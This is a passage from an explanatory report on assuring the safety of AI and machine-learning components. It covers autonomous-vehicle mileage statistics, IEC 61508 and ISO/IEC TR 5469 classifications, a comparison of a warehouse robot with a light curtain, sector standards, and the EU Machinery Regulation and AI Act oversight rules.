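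Exposure also has to be counted in encounters with the hazard being tested. Ten million miles of clear freeway provide no evidence of how Waymo's cars handle cones. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any, however many miles that takes.

Engineers can reduce testing by combining measurements of a system's parts. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They use the term "approval trap" for building a car and then trying to prove it safe by field testing alone.

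In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss none, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the three miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about

(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

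Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so this method needs a hundredth of the data. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from two sensors at once, the true risk is ten times higher, and 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from understanding how the sensors work and testing them in fog.

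### What an update does to earlier evidence

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo defends this by pointing out that recent miles dominate the total, that smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic braking. The combined total is a reasonable way to judge what the programme has achieved so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next version Waymo installs.

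Suppose an update makes all earlier miles irrelevant and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. The table gives the clean record the new version would need to show that it is better than human drivers, using only its own miles.

| Outcome | Miles needed without an event | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.9 million | 3.3 days |
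| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 25 days |
| Death | 275 million | 16 months |

In practice it would take somewhat longer, because even a good version has some injury crashes. A version that stays in use for a month could still drive enough miles to support a safety claim about injuries, but it would be replaced long before it had driven enough to support one about deaths.

Miles driven on earlier software remain at least partly relevant after most updates. A change to how the car handles cones, for example, probably leaves its response to cyclists much as it was. But retraining a neural network can alter behaviour nobody meant to change, so engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and look for differences. The old record is still useful evidence where the versions agree, but the new version needs its own tests where they differ. This comparison is part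 of the safety case, so relying on the mileage after every update still requires analysis.

The X-62A's engineers avoided this problem by keeping the safety trips unchanged while they changed the agents. A fixed collision-avoidance system could provide some of the same protection in a car. It would not have helped on Route 101, where the cars hit nothing but should not have been on the road.

### Where a record can replace proof

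Waymo's record is better evidence about injuries on city streets than any proof now available. Human drivers cause injuries often enough for the rate to be measured, thousands of Waymo cars share the same software, and the law requires the company to report crashes. A driving error usually affects only a few people, so regulators can act on early crashes before the total grows large. Those crashes are still unacceptable to the people in them, so the safety case has to be made before the cars are deployed.

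The operator of a single plant has none of these advantages. By the 3/n rule, the owner of the imaginary distillation column would need 300,000 years without a rupture to support the target of one rupture in 100,000 years. The evidence for meeting that target therefore has to come from analysing and testing the relief valve and the shutdown system, which engineers can do without waiting for an accident.

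Freeway driving falls between the two. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo can't show that by driving more miles on city streets, but it could by testing thousands of varied closures in simulation, on test tracks and with a human driver ready to take over. Although it takes 3,000 closures without a failure to support the claim that the fix works, a bad fix can fail within the first hundred.

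## Standards and European law for safety functions that use AI

The maker of a factory robot has no operating record comparable to Waymo's mileage to show an inspector. This matters little if a conventional device stops the robot whenever someone approaches. If a camera and a neural network do that job instead, the network is part of the safety function, and the robot keeps moving when the network misses a person.

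### How IEC 61508 assures ordinary software

Nobody can measure the rate of systematic failure in code, so IEC 61508 regulates how people write it. Developers first write a specification for each software safety function. They also state its systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for how well their methods guard against systematic faults. In the 2025 draft of the standard's new software part, IEC ties the choice of methods to this grade and extends the rules to development tools and later modifications.

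For the rule "open the relief valve at 2.6 bar or more", engineers would link the requirement to part of the design, specific lines of code, and tests at and just below 2.6 bar. These links show that every requirement has code and a test (forward traceability) and that every piece of code serves a requirement (backward traceability). Reviewers also check coding rules, analyse the code without running it, and run tests that exercise every branch. When someone changes the program, an impact analysis identifies which parts need checking again.

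Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* interprets the 2010 edition as not recommending AI above SIL 1. This interpretation seems to be based on a table entry about using AI to correct faults in running software, which is a much narrower topic. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from Germany's occupational safety commission (KAN), found no usable information on AI in the standard, which is probably a more accurate reading.

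### Where a trained network does not fit

The most detailed comparison of these methods with machine learning is in TR 5469, a technical report from ISO and IEC that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 line by line. Most of the methods work for the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic, but coding standards and static analysis are much harder to apply to the trained model because its behaviour depends on weights that no programmer wrote.

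A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian" is hard to specify fully, because a complete description of how pedestrians look would have to include someone in a wheelchair and someone half hidden by a pallet. Developers also cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. Existing sensor standards sometimes make the specification easier. They define the detection of a person through measurable quantities, such as how many pixels must return a value within a given tolerance, and a developer can use that definition for a network too.

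Impact analysis is difficult too, because retraining can change more than engineers intended, as with Waymo's updates. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that a developer can't rely on a general-purpose network's earlier validation after adapting it to a task, because the adaptation changes the weights.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) argues that the number of samples needed makes established black-box and requirement-based testing impossible, but TR 5469 lists black-box testing as applicable to AI. Both positions are defensible, since such tests can be run on a network, but passing them gives little evidence of how it handles inputs that lie between the tested ones.

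TR 5469 therefore recommends building the test data from the hazard analysis. Developers check that the data include every dangerous scenario, cover the reasonable variations of each, and contain enough varied examples. They also check that the network's output stays stable under small changes to the input. Testing every combination is usually impractical. Ten attributes of a scene, such as lighting, posture and clothing, with five values each, give almost 10 million combinations. Testing every pair of values means covering only 1,125 pairs, and each scene covers 45 of them. Testing pairs is practical but can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, so the report suggests stricter coverage where the risk is high.

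### The levels and classes of TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI: a learned component that carries out a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by conventional safety functions, and AI that engineers use to design a safety function. ISO/IEC also notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI.

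An example scheme in the report divides these uses into six usage levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | Network that stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, no automatic decisions | Model that diagnoses a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Model that writes shutdown logic |
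| B2 | Used only in development, no automatic decisions | Model that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controller that changes how often a shutdown is needed |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Segregated model that schedules deliveries |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The class depends on what engineers can establish about a component in its application, not on the algorithm alone. A formula with a few learned coefficients may be in Class I if an engineer can check each coefficient, while a deep network is more likely to be in Class II or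 III.

The level and class together determine what is acceptable:

- At level D, existing standards apply whatever the class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.
- At levels A1 to C, Class I needs only the existing standards, and Class II needs additional requirements suited to the level.
- At levels A1 to C, Class III had no known acceptable route when the report came out in January 2024.

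Components at levels A1 to C must also finish learning before they enter service. Only a component at level D may keep learning while it runs.

At a plant like the one at Yokkaichi, an agent in normal control changes how often the shutdown system has to act, which is TR 5469's own example of level C. IEC 61511 lets the plant use such an agent without certifying it, provided the protective layers can handle its errors. On a strict reading of TR 5469, however, the agent must be in Class I or II. A large language model would probably be in Class III and would therefore be ruled out at level C. The owner could add fixed limits that keep the agent from affecting the protection, and then argue for level D. TR 5469 imposes no requirements and presents its scheme only as an example, so an owner can depart from the scheme without breaking a rule.

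### A camera network and a light curtain

Suppose a hazard analysis requires SIL 2 for the function that stops a robot when a person approaches, and people approach ten times an hour. At that frequency, the hourly scale applies, and the function must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If missed people were the only kind of failure, it would have to miss fewer than one in 10 million approaches.

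TR 5469 works through a similar function on a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. A conventional program turns these distances into a three-dimensional map, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The robot can therefore stop for a person without the network recognising them as one, and the rule that triggers the stop is deterministic. However, if the network estimates that a person one metre away is four metres away, the rule will not stop the robot.

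The report assigns the network to level A1 and Class II. The network's maker has to define a correct distance image, the range of inputs to test and the point at which testing is complete. The maker also has to show what happens if the warehouse differs from the training pictures, and to have the results reviewed independently. The report gives no pass criteria for these requirements, so a maker could address all of them carefully and still not have demonstrated SIL 2.

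Suppose a robot arm works in a fenced cell with a certified light curtain across the entrance. The curtain is a row of light beams, and the arm loses power when anything blocks one. The curtain's specification is one sentence long, and an assessor can test it with a rod. A neural network plans the arm's movements but has no part in stopping the arm. *AI at work* (2021) calls this kind of arrangement a classic safety function and states that an earlier ISO and IEC report on trustworthy AI offered only such measures for safety-critical functions, with light barriers as the example.

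The planning network isn't automatically at level D, though. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm needs half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. If the network plans a faster movement that takes 0.8 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.28 metres and can be hit even though the curtain worked correctly. A fixed speed and load limit outside the network would prevent this. The network might also drop parts so often that workers keep entering the cell to pick them up. The curtain would then have to stop the arm more often, which is a level C effect.

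With those problems under control, the light curtain is much easier to assure, but it can't distinguish a person from a pallet and can't travel with a warehouse robot. A camera network may be worth the extra work where people and robots share the floor. A designer can also combine the network with a conventional sensor, so that the network slows the robot when someone is still several metres away and the sensor stops it if they come closer. If the network misses someone, only the early slowdown is lost, and the required sensor is still in place to stop the robot.

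### The next editions

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification. The first part, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, contains requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part gives guidance, and experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. The third part contains application examples. It covers the same three uses of AI and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI.

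Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project page. The draft can still change a great deal, so a manufacturer shouldn't treat its examples as settled.

IEC registered the software part of the third edition of IEC 61508 for formal approval in June 2026, and voting on the general part closed on 13 November, according to IEC (2026). The general part now explains how AI relates to its scope. Under the 2025 draft, the standard applied to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft gave no such route for Class III software, though a SIL could still apply to the hardware that runs it.

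If the final text keeps this wording, the makers of the warehouse robot will need both documents, and the new edition of IEC 61508 could be published before the specification it depends on. Makers could use TR 5469 in the meantime, but it offers considerations rather than requirements, so an assessor would have less to check the robot against than with the specification.

### Road vehicles, aircraft and trains

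Car makers work under ISO 26262, which adapts functional safety to road vehicles. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address the unique characteristics of machine learning. It recommended setting different requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify. It also recommended using machine learning only in individual components, which would rule out a single network that turns camera images directly into steering.

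ISO/PAS 8800, from ISO (2024), covers the application of ISO 26262 to AI systems, and a late draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), had separate chapters on architecture and data. It is more specific than TR 5469 because it covers only road vehicles. It complements ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise when a sensor or algorithm works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Functional safety handles these hazards poorly. A typical case is a camera network that misses a pedestrian in fog even though no part is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 is already under revision, and ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists February proposals for separate parts on concepts and on general requirements.

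In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, issued guidance in 2024 for AI systems that assist a person or work with one as a team, leaving more independent systems for later. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which extends the usual development evidence to the training data and the learning process. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for aircraft makers.

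Railways are the most restrictive of the three. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that on the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking and train speed control are SIL 4 functions, and even door management is SIL 3. They say railways don't use AI at such levels because its accuracy is limited, models remain vulnerable to inputs unlike their training data, and current standards don't fully address AI, which makes compliance hard to assess.

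Explanations of a network's output don't yet solve this. Many explanation tools produce a simplified account after the model has answered, and that account may not match how the model reached its answer. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues think that only models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees, are currently a safe choice when an explanation has to be trustworthy. But such models may be too simple to detect an obstacle in an image.

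They also recommend defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In a welding-inspection example, the domain allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees and displaced by up to 5 millimetres. A conventional program can reject images outside such limits. This is harder for a train in open country. Engineers who widen the domain and retrain the model must also go through a long and costly change process.

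Schnitzer and colleagues show how a safety case for a driverless regional train might deal with this. They list known weaknesses of AI, break each into specific goals, and set a pass-or-fail requirement for each goal. For example, "robustness" in general can't be tested, so a requirement might instead cover performance in fog of a stated density. They warn that a threshold for one component may give false confidence about the whole train, so safety, AI and railway experts have to judge the evidence together. The argument also depends on the list of weaknesses being complete.

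### The Machinery Regulation

Standards bind a manufacturer only through a contract or a law. In the European Union, the law for robots and most other machines will be the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories an independent organisation known as a notified body has to take part. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

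The phrase "self-evolving" clearly fits a network that keeps learning after sale, but it may not fit the warehouse robot's network if the maker trained it once and then froze it. A narrow reading, which excludes frozen networks, would leave very little in the category, because TR 5469 permits only completed, offline learning in a safety function. A broad reading would include almost any safety function built with machine learning. The broad reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, since freezing a network doesn't make it predictable on new inputs. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading risks learning that it needed an assessor only after the machine is on sale.

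The question does not arise for the light-curtain design as long as the planning network has no part in the safety function. Even then, the Regulation prohibits a machine with self-evolving behaviour from acting outside its defined task and movement space.

A notified body also needs criteria to assess a product against. A product that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal for a particular law, is presumed to conform to that law. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) notes that the European version of IEC 61508 did not have this status, though a manufacturer could use it to support a declaration of conformity. Machine makers more often use two standards derived from it, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. Until a harmonised standard covers trained networks, two notified bodies could reasonably ask the same manufacturer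 for different evidence.

### Safety components and human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The camera network meets the first condition, but the planning network doesn't. Behind a properly placed light curtain, the planning network probably doesn't meet the second condition either, unless its failure could send a part flying over the fence.

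Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI safety component in a product such as a machine or lift was "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, only if the law for that product required a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation's treatment of self-evolving systems therefore mattered under both laws. A separate list in the Act also makes safety components high-risk in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves most of its requirements to the laws of those sectors.

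Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The Article requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, but doesn't specify whether oversight should take the form of human approval or human supervision. For a network that has half a second to stop a robot, sensible oversight would be to test the network at the start of each shift, investigate every time it misses a person, and take the robot out of service if the misses continue. Letting people override a system can also do harm. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because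 they don't know about black ice and can't understand why the car is going so slowly.

### The Digital Omnibus and the argument about double regulation

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as gas supply, and in August 2027 for AI in products. The supporting standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. This proposal led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026. The political agreement behind the law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

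The same agreement took machinery out of the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission is instead to add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation, much as the Act already did for cars and aircraft through their own laws. A robot maker therefore faces the Machinery Regulation in January 2027, with more detailed AI rules to follow. (Much published advice still gives the old dates and the old treatment of machinery, so makers should work from the amended text.)

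Machine builders had argued that machinery law and the AI Act regulated the same risk twice. A company whose robot stops for people would have had to prove it safe under machinery law, then carry out risk management, documentation and testing for the same function under the AI Act, possibly using standards from a different committee. Small manufacturers would have found this hardest, and some might have kept an older, less capable sensor to avoid the paperwork.

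Defenders of the original arrangement could reply that the AI Act already allowed one assessment, one technical file and one declaration to cover both laws. They could add that the duties only partly overlap. The AI Act has detailed rules on training data, record-keeping and monitoring after sale, while machinery law developed around equipment whose designers could specify what it did.

The industry is right that a second assessment of the same stopping function would add cost without necessarily making anyone safer. But the rules on training data matter for the safety of a neural network that processes camera images, because the data determine much of what a specification would otherwise define. Moving machinery to its own law loses little protection if the Commission's new requirements cover the data, the testing and the effects of retraining. Until the Commission adopts them, how these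 are assessed will depend largely on the notified body and on whether the manufacturer's network counts as self-evolving.
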